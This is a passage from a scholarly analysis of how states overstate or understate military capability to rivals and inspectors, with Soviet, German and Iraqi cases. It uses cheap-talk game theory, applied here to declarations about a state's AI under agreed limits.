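Khrushchev went further in November 1959, boasting that the Soviet Union had stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to wipe all its probable opponents from the face of the earth, according to Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*. The real force was small. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was very difficult to operate, and Mihalka writes that the leadership decided not to deploy it in great numbers. In late 1957, American analysts had projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In September 1961, an American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

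Khrushchev's boasts included no number that anyone could check. After he repeated them in January 1960, a Soviet commentary's answer to the question of how many rockets the country had was "Enough!" Soviet publications also withheld nearly all technical details. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service found only one article, in a paramilitary society's magazine, that gave a range and accuracy for the tested missile. Soviet officials thus exaggerated their missile force while keeping secret the facts that would have shown its size.

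Some American writers later argued that Soviet leaders had merely been boasting about their growing strategic forces as a whole, including the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. Mihalka rejects this because the statements stressed rockets of intercontinental range. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, blame the American overestimate of the intercontinental force on Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the missile tests, as well as on the boasts. The tests made the boasts more believable, because a country that had shown it could build one such missile could plausibly have built a hundred.

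Fear of attack was probably only part of the motive. American bombers could strike deep into the Soviet Union from nearby bases, and Soviet forces could do little in return, so Khrushchev had good reason to discourage an attack. But Mihalka also thinks Khrushchev needed to appear strong to support an ambitious foreign policy. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) likewise treats the deception as an attempt to get political benefits from strategic weapons. The case is evidence that a weak state may overstate its strength, but not that the boasts prevented an attack, since the United States might not have attacked anyway.

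### The German air force before and after March 1935

Germany first hid its air force and then exaggerated it. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have military aircraft. The manufacturer Anthony Fokker smuggled 120 fighters and 400 engines to the Netherlands, leaving a few airframes behind for Allied inspectors to find. German pilots later trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. As late as 1933, the government falsely reported that foreign bombers had flown over Berlin, to support its complaint that Germany was defenceless. Gordon (2018), in *Long-Term Deception*, concludes that German air power was never as limited as governments claimed in the 1920s, nor as formidable as Hitler claimed in 1935.

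In March 1935, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, and his colleague Anthony Eden met Hitler in Berlin. The German air force had officially existed for only a fortnight, but Hitler falsely told them that it was already as strong as the Royal Air Force (RAF). According to *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of a history of the RAF, Germany had 584 operational aircraft in December 1934 and could not have had more than 1,000 by March. The RAF had at least 3,000, including reserves.

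However, Hitler may have been confused. Britain had 880 first-line aircraft (those in regular squadrons, excluding reserves) the previous November. If Hitler compared this with Germany's total, the two forces would have looked about equal. According to the history, confusion is more likely than a lie, since German officials later played the claim down. In the same conversation in which he overstated Germany's current capability, Hitler understated its intentions by saying that his eventual aim was parity with France.

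German officials repainted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. They also showed off a fast, hand-built bomber that factories could not mass-produce to the same standard. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German factories and told Allied officials that Germany was too strong to attack. Gordon reports that the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took this assessment to the Munich conference in 1938. Gordon cautiously suggests that inflated estimates may have made British leaders reluctant to consider using force.

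The main change in 1935 was that discovery became less dangerous for Germany. The Allied inspectorate had left in January 1927, and by the autumn of 1934 the secret air force had grown so obvious that the British government discussed it in Parliament. *Airpower in 20th Century* recounts that Britain, France and Italy protested only mildly when Germany openly broke the treaty the following March. Germany now had little to lose by admitting that it had an air force. But it could still lose a great deal if Britain and France attacked before that force was ready, so looking strong was more useful than looking compliant.

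This sequence fits the understatement view while the limit had some force, and fits the overstatement view only after Germany stopped expecting anyone to enforce it. Khrushchev also made his boasts when no treaty capped Soviet missiles. So neither case shows a state exaggerating a capability that an enforced agreement forbade.

### Rearmament and exposure

A bluff can leave a weak state worse off if its rivals respond by arming. The British Air Staff correctly believed that the RAF was still considerably stronger than the German air force, but the Cabinet believed Hitler. In May 1935 the government announced that it would increase its first-line strength at home to 1,512 aircraft by March 1937, two years earlier than the Air Staff had originally proposed. Hitler's claim probably helped to bring the date forward, though Britain also had evidence that German production was speeding up.

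The United States reacted on a larger scale. Bird and Bird write that Soviet successes with the ICBM and with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, led it to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Those successes were real, so the boasts cannot have been the only cause. Photographs from U-2 spy planes and Corona satellites then exposed the bluff, and by October 1961 American officials were publicly saying that the Soviet Union was behind. In Mihalka's account, Khrushchev tried to catch up in 1962 by secretly placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which brought on the Cuban missile crisis.

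A government that expects an attack within a year may think a bluff worthwhile even if it will face a stronger rival in five years. Germany bluffed and still had its lead in September 1939, with 3,609 first-line aircraft to the RAF's 1,476 at home, although British factories were by then producing as many aircraft each month as German ones. A bluff can gain time for a state that is arming quickly, but a state that cannot use that time to build real strength will be in more danger once its rivals have rearmed.

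Better surveillance may change what a government exaggerates without making it more honest. After the missile crisis, Soviet leaders stopped exaggerating how many missiles they had and made claims about quality instead. They spoke of missile defences, mobile launchers and a "global rocket" as if these were ready, when some were still in development. Photographs can show that a launch site is empty, but they reveal much less about whether a defence would work.

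Governments may also change course when they see that exaggeration is encouraging a rival to arm. At a Soviet air display in July 1955, foreign visitors saw 29 heavy bombers fly past, although later estimates suggest that the country had only about ten in operation. The display reinforced American predictions of a large bomber fleet. When General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, visited in 1956, his hosts showed him only seven heavy bombers and took him to an outdated engine factory. Mihalka believes that they wanted to bring the American estimates down. He describes a similar reversal in Germany in the late 1930s. Officials there saw that inflated figures in the British press were encouraging Britain to rearm, so they spread the story that German rearmament would only keep pace with Britain's. Fear of a stronger enemy can thus lead a state to exaggerate its strength when an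 attack seems near, and to understate it when the rival has started to build up its forces.

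## The case that the direction depends on who is listening

Khrushchev and Hitler were speaking mainly to rivals. On the third view, a state that also had to satisfy inspectors would overstate its AI capabilities to rivals and understate them to inspectors. Whether this would work depends partly on whether each audience hears what the state tells the other.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) works out when a speaker in this position can be believed. In its model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, and two listeners do not. The speaker makes a claim, and each listener then picks one of two actions, wanting the one that suits the truth. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's action. The claim is cheap talk, meaning it affects his payoff only through those actions.

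A listener has reason to believe the speaker only if the speaker would not gain by lying in either situation. In private, the speaker's gain depends on that listener alone, but in public both listeners hear the same claim, so his combined gain from the two matters. A speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will therefore be honest in public, but one who is honest in public might lie to either listener in private. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five outcomes.

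| Outcome | Believable in private | Believable in public |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | To both listeners | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | To one listener only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | To neither | Yes |
| Subversion | To one listener only | No |
| No communication | To neither | No |

Suppose a firm would be honest with investors in private but would always try to discourage a possible competitor. If investors matter more to the firm, their presence keeps its public statements honest. This is called one-sided discipline. If the competitor matters more, investors can no longer trust the firm's public statements, which is called subversion. Mutual discipline can arise when a firm wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe the firm if it spoke to them privately, but it can't tell both lies in an announcement that both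 will hear, so the truth may serve it best.

### Rivals and inspectors as the two listeners

The version here adapts Farrell and Gibbons's model to weapons inspections, which they do not discuss. A state is strong if its AI exceeds the agreed limit, and weak otherwise. Rivals want to be cautious towards a strong state and bold towards a weak one. Inspectors want to penalise a strong state and give a weak one relief, for instance by lifting sanctions. The table shows what the state gains or loses when each audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

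| | From rivals | From inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | Gains a | Loses b |
| Weak state | Loses c | Gains d |

In private, both kinds of state would tell rivals that they were strong and inspectors that they were weak, so neither audience would have reason to listen. In public, a strong state tells the truth if a is at least b, and a weak state does so if d is at least c. If a is 5, b is 3, d is 4 and c is 2, either kind of state gains a net 2 from honesty, and both audiences can believe what they hear, which is called mutual discipline.

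If heavier penalties raise b to 8, a strong state would lose 3 by being honest, so it poses as weak. Weak states still truthfully call themselves weak, so every false claim is an understatement. If b stays at 3 but a threatening neighbour raises c to 6, a weak state would lose 2 by being honest, so it poses as strong and every false claim is an overstatement. If b is 8 and c is 6, each kind of state wants to pass for the other. Listeners could not correct for this by taking every claim to mean its opposite, because the states would then switch their claims.

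| | d is at least c | c is greater than d |
|---|---|---|
| a is at least b | Honest | Overstated |
| b is greater than a | Understated | Uninformative |

The other two views are then special cases of this rule. When Hitler boasted in 1935, no one was enforcing the limit on German air power, so b and d were close to zero and a weak state had a clear incentive to claim strength. If a rival would attack to destroy the capability, looking strong is dangerous with both audiences, so the state understates its capability to both. However, these cases do not test the rule, since it is easy to choose payoffs that fit once the outcome is known.

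Honesty may also be harder to achieve than the example suggests. The letters a and c measure how much rivals' caution is worth to a strong state and a weak state, respectively. The example makes a larger, but a weak state usually suffers more if it is attacked. If c is greater than a, public honesty requires d to be greater than b, so inspectors' approval must be worth more to a weak state than to a strong one. That could happen if a strong state expected inspectors to discover its lie eventually, so that the approval it won would not last. Public honesty may therefore depend on inspections as well as on the audience.

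An agreement also can't easily make states honest by increasing the rewards for compliance, because a strong state that successfully posed as weak would collect them too. So b would rise along with d. Suppose that a is 5, b is 3, c is 6 and d is 4, so that weak states overstate. If the rewards grow by 2, both kinds of state are just willing to be honest. If they grow by 3, b exceeds a and strong states start to understate.

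### What a false claim leaves listeners believing

A listener who knows which way claims err still does not know the truth about a particular state. If all states say they are weak, the claim gives rivals and inspectors no reason to change their minds. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) generalise the model in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* and note that claims may convey some information even then, if both the speaker and a listener are unpredictable.

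Suppose b is 8, the other payoffs are as in the first example, and 40 percent of states are strong. Inspectors want to penalise a state if they think the chance that it is strong is above 25 percent, and rivals hold back if they think it is above 30 percent. In one stable outcome, half of the strong states confess and the other half say they are weak. A state that claims to be weak then has exactly a 25 percent chance of being strong. Rivals act boldly, and inspectors, who have no reason to prefer penalising or not, penalise three in eight of the states that make the claim. A strong state expects to lose 3 whether it confesses or lies, so it is willing to do either. Claims of weakness are still sometimes false, but they now carry some information. But inspectors also penalise three in eight of the weak states, which have broken no rule.

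A state may prefer to say nothing even when both audiences would believe what it said. In the first example, with b at 3, suppose both audiences start out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the state is strong. Rivals hold back if they see more than a 20 percent chance, but inspectors penalise the state only if they see more than a 50 percent chance. If the state stays silent, rivals hold back and inspectors don't penalise it. Silence is worth 5 to a strong state and 4 to a weak one, while honesty is worth 2 to either. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who keeps two candidates for promotion from leaving by not telling them which will get the job. They expect such speakers to avoid public statements, though the speakers may still make private ones that nobody believes.

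This reasoning gives states a motive for strategic ambiguity even if they don't refuse inspectors, whereas the motive in Baliga and Sjöström's model depends on refusing them. But the reasoning holds only if inspectors need stronger evidence than rivals do. If inspectors acted on a 20 percent chance that the state was strong, and rivals held back only above 50 percent, a silent state would face both penalties and rivals that were not deterred. A strong state would lose 3 by staying silent and a weak one would lose 2, and both would do better to speak honestly.

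### How students behaved in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to a sender, who then reported heads or tails and was free to lie. Receivers saw the report and chose an action. The students first played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds in which two receivers saw the same message. Roles and partners changed every round. Each two-receiver game combined two of the one-receiver games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a second receiver.

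The mutual discipline game has the same structure as the example with rivals and inspectors. Whatever the coin showed, the sender wanted one receiver to believe heads and the other to believe tails. If heads stands for strong, the payoffs were 20 points for a and d and 10 for b and c. Senders told the truth 43 percent of the time in one private version, 63 percent in the other, and 94 percent when both receivers were listening.

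The table gives the results for all five public games. A receiver counts as believing the message if they chose the action that would be best if it were true. The theory predicts rates of truth and belief of 100 percent in the first three games and 50 percent in the last two.

| Public game | Truthful messages | First receiver believed | Second receiver believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100% | 98% | 97% |
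| One-sided discipline | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Senders responded to the second listener as predicted in all ten comparisons between private and public games, and receivers did so in eight. The worst failure was by the second receiver under one-sided discipline, where the sender would have misled that receiver in private but had more to gain from being honest with the first. In that game, 92 percent of the messages were true, but the second receiver acted on only 17 percent of them. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that the students in this role considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. An inspector who thought only about a state's motive to deceive inspectors could make the same mistake and dismiss a reliable public statement.

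Receivers also trusted private messages too much. In the two private versions of the mutual discipline game, they believed 81 and 85 percent of messages, although the sender had a reason to mislead them. A government facing such listeners could gain by tailoring its claims to each audience. With practice, receivers made fewer mistakes in the public games, especially the ones they had found hardest.

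Other experiments give less support to the theory. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) found that speaking in public disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. Subjects also seemed to reason less deeply about one another when communication was public. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016) cast the sender as a firm with reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. Messages were more truthful than theory predicts, and the listeners noticed, but their decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than without messages.

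The students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment could see everyone's payoffs on a screen, but governments have to guess how much a rival fears attack or sanctions. So they may not know whether having more than one audience does anything to keep the rival's public statements honest.

### When capability comes in degrees

When there are only two levels of strength, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private can also be honest with both in public. McLean (2008) showed in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* that this may not hold with three levels. Suppose that a state's AI may be far below the limit, just below it or above it, and that each audience has a different response to each level. The table gives the state's payoff from each audience when that audience's response matches the AI's true level. Any other response gives the state a payoff of zero. The numbers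 are invented, but they meet McLean's conditions.

| True level | From inspectors | From rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the limit | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Just below the limit | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| Above the limit | −8 | +5 | −3 |

When only inspectors are listening, a state far below the limit says so and gains 4. The others stay vague, and the inspectors treat them as just below the limit. When only rivals are listening, a state above the limit says so and gains 5, while the others stay vague. In public, a state at either extreme would lose overall by telling the truth, so it copies whatever states just below the limit say. Except in the special case where inspectors would read vagueness as weakness and rivals would read it as strength, neither audience learns anything, an outcome McLean calls mutual subversion. Here, making everything public would destroy information that each audience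 could have had in private.

In Goltsman and Pavlov's version of the model, capability can take any value from 0 to 1, and mutual subversion cannot occur. Each listener's bias is how far its preferred response lies above or below the speaker's. A speaker who cares equally about both listeners behaves in public as if facing a single listener with the average of their biases. If all values are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the gap between the actual and preferred responses, the speaker can convey information only when the relevant bias is smaller than 0.25 in either direction.

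Suppose inspectors want to be 0.5 stricter than the state would like, and rivals want to be 0.3 less cautious. Neither audience could trust what the state told it in private. If the state addresses both in public, the biases partly cancel, leaving an average of 0.1 in the inspectors' direction. The state still has some reason to understate, but it can credibly say whether its capability is above or below 0.7. The claim to be above 0.7 is more precise because it covers a narrower range. It is also a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker with the audience hearing it. If the two biases cancelled exactly, the state could truthfully report its exact level.

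### Confidential declarations and public speeches

Mutual discipline requires each audience to hear what the state tells the other. If an agreement keeps declarations confidential while ministers speak in public, a state can tell inspectors it is weak and everyone else it is strong. A strong state that does this understates to inspectors, while a weak one overstates to rivals. The two claims are the same in either case, so someone who obtained both would know that one was false but not which.

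The risk of a leak can restore honesty. Suppose each audience believes what it is told unless both statements come to light. If they do, inspectors believe the boast and rivals believe the declaration, both of which hurt the state. In the first example, a strong state that told each audience a different story would gain 5 if undetected and lose 3 if exposed. Honesty is worth 2, so the strong state is honest if the chance of exposure is above three in eight. A weak state would gain 4 or lose 2, so it is honest if the chance is above one in three.

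But the risk of exposure does not always make a state honest. If b is 8, a strong state would lose 3 by telling everyone the truth and nothing by telling everyone it is weak. Once the chance of exposure exceeds about 38 percent, the state stops boasting to rivals and understates its strength to both audiences.

If inspectors can check a declaration themselves, it is no longer cheap talk, and they do not need a second audience to keep the state honest. Confidentiality may then do little harm, and it can make inspection safer for the state. Separating the audiences matters more for claims that inspectors cannot check, such as statements about what a government intends to do.

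Public and private statements can also work better together than either does alone. Goltsman and Pavlov give an example in which a friendly listener wants the same response as the speaker, and a second listener wants a response 0.25 higher. The speaker first announces publicly whether the true value is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the speaker privately tells the friendly listener the exact value. If it is below, the speaker adds nothing. A speaker with a high value is less tempted to claim a low one, because that would mean losing the chance to give the friendly listener the exact value. The speaker's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 if all communication is public and 0.146 if it is all private. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a state might admit to a high level in public and give the details only to a neutral technical body.

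### Governments with several voices

Different parts of a government can have different aims, though the model assumes a single speaker. A defence minister may care only about deterring rivals, and the office that drafts the declaration may care only about avoiding sanctions. The minister then has reason to claim strength and the office to claim weakness, even if both audiences hear both claims. No one in the government weighs a against b, or c against d, unless someone with authority over both the minister and the office has to approve what they say.

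A state may also have more than two audiences. *The Courtroom of World Opinion*, a talk at Stanford University, describes how states in nuclear crises also address an international audience that can reward, condemn and sanction them. McLean finds that a speaker may sometimes need two additional listeners to keep him honest with a third. Suppose b is 8 and a strong state would lose 3 by being honest with rivals and inspectors. If its allies would give it 4 for being open about its strength, it would again do better by being honest.

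A second audience can also change what a state does, not just what it says. *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (Wolford 2014) models a government that wants an enemy to think it is willing to fight, but also needs a coalition partner that fears an expensive war. Against a strong enemy, the need for the partner discourages bluffing. Against a weaker one, a government that would fight may hide how far it is prepared to go. Wolford's example is preparing a bombing campaign instead of an invasion, which may fail to convince the enemy and so lead to war. Here too the second audience can prevent an overstatement or cause an understatement, although mobilising forces is costly and so isn't cheap talk.

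A weak state may find it harder to convince inspectors of its weakness than a strong state would to convince rivals of its strength. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that it is generally harder for states to convince others that their goals are compatible than to show that they are willing to fight. This is partly because the actions that would prove good intentions, such as cutting forces, can leave even an honest state less secure. A leader who really means to fight risks little by making a public threat, because he does not expect to back down. Yoder is writing about goals, so his argument supports the comparison between weak and strong states only if the same holds for capabilities.

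Katagiri and Min, in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They conclude that private messages were a more precise channel than public ones, and that material actions shaped leaders' perceptions more than any diplomatic statement did. This evidence does not support a general claim that public statements are more informative. It does not refute mutual discipline either, because that concerns a speaker with opposite reasons to mislead two audiences. But Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their model, and a government that must deal with the same counterpart again next month may have reason to be honest in private.

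## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: was the ambiguity deliberate?

Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the usual example of a state caught between inspectors and a rival. From 1991 it had to prove to the United Nations that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also feared Iran, which it had fought from 1980 to 1988. When American-led forces invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons, many people concluded that Saddam had kept suspicion alive to deter Iran. Several scholars who have since read his government's records disagree.

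### From the ceasefire to the invasion

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq could have no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and no missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, would oversee most of the disarmament, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would deal with the nuclear programme. If Iraq disarmed, the Council could lift the sanctions it had adopted when Iraq invaded Kuwait. But the resolution did not make relief automatic, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer points out in *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), a talk based on Iraqi and UN records. The Council would decide, and some of its members had just fought Iraq.

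Iraqi weapons scientists advised their government to disclose everything. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, overruled them and had Iraq declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials denied that any such programme existed, then admitted within days that it did.

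Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. Officials began to admit this in 1992, saying they had feared an attack if they revealed more weapons. Inspectors could no longer establish how much Iraq had owned, so they could not confirm that all of it was gone.

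In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraqi officials packed documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, Iraq then admitted to every programme it thought Kamil could reveal.

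The sanctions stayed, and Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. Inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. They returned in late 2002 under Resolution 1441, which also required a new declaration. Iraq submitted one of thousands of pages that December, maintaining that it had no banned weapons or active programmes. Inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, but Iraq's statements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were essentially true. The invasion began in March 2003.

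### What Saddam said about Iran, and what others inferred

The claim that Saddam was bluffing draws heavily on the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the missing weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by the group's head, Charles Duelfer, concludes that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s, but that Saddam thought it too dangerous to let Iran know this. On this account, he wanted the UN to believe he had disarmed and lift sanctions, while Iran stayed unsure and held back. The report adds that, in Saddam's view, the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion "gave pause to Iran".

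The group's witnesses were less definite. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a presidential adviser, said that Saddam wanted to avoid appearing weak but never discussed deception as a policy. Humam Abd al-Khaliq, a former minister, said that ego kept Saddam from admitting in public that the weapons programme was ineffective, and that Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing. Neither man described a decision to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons. The group also warned that detainees were trying to avoid prosecution, and it found al-Majid evasive on most sensitive subjects. The evidence on motive is also mixed. Senior officials ranked Iran as Iraq's main enemy, but none told the group that an Iranian attack had been imminent at any time between 1991 and 2003.

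Saddam gave his account to FBI agent George Piro in 20 formal interviews and at least five "casual conversations" between February and June 2004. In the FBI's reports of these sessions, which Battle introduces in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009), Saddam denies that Iraq had any WMD left. When the FBI released the reports, Kessler wrote in *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest* that Saddam had let the world believe he had such weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran. But the passage Kessler quotes from Piro's notes is about inspectors. Saddam said he had refused to let them return because he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities" than about how the United States would respond. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009), he feared that Iran would learn from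 the inspectors where to strike.

A government can hide the state of its defences without wanting anyone to think it has chemical weapons. The British Admiralty kept its shortages secret in 1932 for much the same reason. Iran might have overestimated Iraq in either case, but Saddam would have wanted Iran to doubt his denials only if he was bluffing about WMD. In *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (2023), the historian Samuel Helfont argues that Piro inferred the bluff himself. He writes that Saddam let slip a fear of Iranian invasion after weeks of questioning, and that Piro took this as the explanation he had been sent to find.

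Duelfer later wrote that Saddam had clearly told Piro he meant to rebuild his WMD. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein* (2009), a hostile blog post, compares this with the FBI's record of the conversation. Asked how Iraq would have handled Iran once sanctions ended, Saddam said he would have sought a security agreement with the United States. Piro replied that this would have taken time and that Iraq would apparently have needed to rebuild its weapons programme. Saddam answered that Iraq "would have done what was necessary". Duelfer may still be right, since several of Saddam's lieutenants also believed that he hoped to rebuild. If so, Iraq misled the UN about its intentions but told the truth about what it had.

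The best evidence that Saddam was addressing two audiences is a speech from June 2000, in which he said that no one could expect Iraq to give up its rifle and live with only a sword while its neighbour had a rifle. In a passage reproduced by 911plus, former CIA director George Tenet recalls that Piro asked Saddam about this line, and that Saddam said he had been addressing both the UN Security Council and Iran. Tenet treats Iraq as having pretended to have WMD, but by his account Saddam's message to the Council was that Iraq's disarmament should be part of a wider disarmament of the Middle East. BBC's *Saddam Says Iraq Ready to Destroy Weapons* (2000) also reported him as saying that Iraq would abandon all its weapons if other countries did the same. An Iranian listener could have taken the rifle line as a vague hint that Iraq had WMD.

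Helfont reports that General Hamdani withdrew the phrase "deterrence by doubt", which he had used in an interview with American researchers. Their interviews with former Iraqi officials had seemed to settle whether the ambiguity was deliberate, because of that phrase. Hamdani later said that Western news reports had influenced him, and that Saddam had never signalled the existence of WMD, even by hints. The idea was also older than the interviews. According to Braut-Hegghammer, UN inspectors suggested to Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq might fear looking disarmed to Iran, and some of the same people worked on the investigation after 2003. They may have recognised in the interviews a theory they already held.

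### Why confession made things worse

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains Iraq's behaviour without assuming that Iraq was bluffing. A past violator faces a cheater's dilemma when it will be punished whether it confesses or keeps denying. If Iraq admitted to another old programme, it showed that its earlier declarations had been false, and the Security Council became less willing to lift sanctions. If it admitted nothing, the inspectors' questions went unanswered and the sanctions remained.

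A dispute over missile fuel shows how this could stop a government from proving its innocence. Iraq had records of how it had used and destroyed its Scud missile propellant, which would have helped inspectors account for it. Iraq hid the records because they would also have shown that it had made part of the propellant itself before 1991.

Saddam's advisers argued about the same problem in May 1995, when inspectors had strong evidence of a biological programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it so that France and Russia could press for an end to sanctions. Hussein Kamil objected that Iraq had hidden the biological work inside its chemical declarations, so a confession would reopen every file. The argument led to a partial admission in July, which Braut-Hegghammer calls ridiculous because there would be little point in making large amounts of biological agent and not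 using it.

A threat works only if the target believes that the punishment will stop once it complies. *Sanctions with Inspectors* calls this the assurance dilemma. Suppose that Iraq valued an end to sanctions at 100 and the harm it expected from a new confession, through harsher inspections or air strikes, at 15. It should then confess only if doing so would raise the chance of sanctions relief by more than 15 percentage points. If inspectors already know the secret, confessing does almost no further harm, so even a small increase in that chance is enough. This matches Iraq's practice, for years, of admitting whatever inspectors could show they already knew. If the sanctions will stay whatever Iraq does, confessing does not raise the chance of relief, so tightening them gives Iraq no more reason to confess, even though it makes relief more valuable.

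The recordings show this belief growing stronger. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that sanctions would end at once, but they did not. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its WMD obligations. The following year, Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. He told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them, and he chose sanctions without inspectors.

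The assurance problem does not explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect a reward. *Sanctions with Inspectors* counts this as a test that its theory fails. He may have hoped to delay an invasion. By February 2003, Iraqi officials were telling the inspectors that war would come whatever anyone did.

They may have been right. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration went to war mainly because it feared Iraqi WMD and Iraq's links to terrorists. If so, convincing proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. The hegemony school holds that the administration went to war to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case proof would probably have changed little. President Bush's remarks support both schools. In February 2002 he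 wondered whether the threat of overthrow might change Saddam's behaviour, and the next month he reportedly told a group of senators, "we're taking him out".

### Inspectors and the men who guarded Saddam

Some of Iraq's obstruction was about Saddam's personal security and had little to do with weapons or sanctions. Helfont summarises work by Gregory Koblentz on the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam from coups by watching his other spies and members of the ruling party. Saddam trusted it most, so he also had it hide weapons after the Gulf War. When UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden them, it was therefore also investigating the agency that protected him.

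Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces and security offices. The United States had already supported one attempt to overthrow him, and its intelligence agencies had penetrated the inspections. He faced the same transparency-security trade-off, but the danger was a coup rather than defeat in war. He would have wanted these sites closed whether or not he had weapons, but analysts in Washington assumed that he closed them because there were weapons inside.

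### What the records support

These explanations overlap, but they predict different errors in what Iraq said.

| Explanation | Expected direction of error | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by doubt | Hints to Iran overstate Iraq's weapons, while its denials to the UN are true | The June 2000 speech; Saddam's talks with Piro |
| Cheater's dilemma | Accounts of past programmes understate them, while denials of present weapons are true | The May 1995 debate; the propellant records |
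| Protecting Saddam | Silence about the security services, with no consistent error about weapons | The disputes over access to palaces and security offices |
| Compliance without reward | Understatement of the past while relief seems possible, then refusal to cooperate | The recordings of 1991 to 1998 |

All four are compatible with a true denial in 2002, so the denial doesn't help us choose between them, but the disclosures of 1995 do. A leader who wanted to keep Iran in doubt should have tried to limit the damage from Kamil's defection. Instead, the government gave orders to provide the UN with information without restrictions, and the CIA later judged that major efforts at concealment ended that year. Admitting to biological bombs and warheads may have made Iraq look more dangerous, but it admitted to them only when it thought Kamil was about to reveal them, as a government would if it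 were trying to limit its punishment.

In early 2002, Iraqi officials also discussed publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. They decided against it, and Braut-Hegghammer has read their reasons. They worried about spreading weapons knowledge in breach of non-proliferation treaties, exposing former suppliers, and revealing how their missiles worked. Security came up only in connection with the missiles, and it was not a main theme. If Iraq had been relying on doubt about its weapons to deter Iran, this discussion was an obvious time for an official to say so.

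Helfont writes that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, nor any solid evidence of Iraqis claiming before 2003 that they had WMD. This is strong evidence against a policy that officials would have had to carry out, but weaker evidence against a private hope, since Saddam shared his thinking with few people. He may have been glad that Iran was unsure, but the records much better support the view that he wanted inspectors to close their files and feared what they would learn about the past. In terms of the three views, Iraq mostly understated. It played down its arsenal while it still had one, and its weapons history after that. By the mid-1990s, its denials that it had weapons were broadly true.

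### A government unsure of its own holdings

Saddam could not be sure that his denials were true. He told Piro that he had several times gathered all his ministers and asked whether Iraq had any WMD that he did not know about. All of them said no. Braut-Hegghammer found several documents in which Saddam and other senior officials sought the same reassurance. She thinks the leaders were struggling to keep track of their scientists, though their questions could also be read as a sign of interest in new weapons. When some scientists proposed new weapons programmes after the inspectors had left, their superiors told them not to proceed because it would violate UN resolutions.

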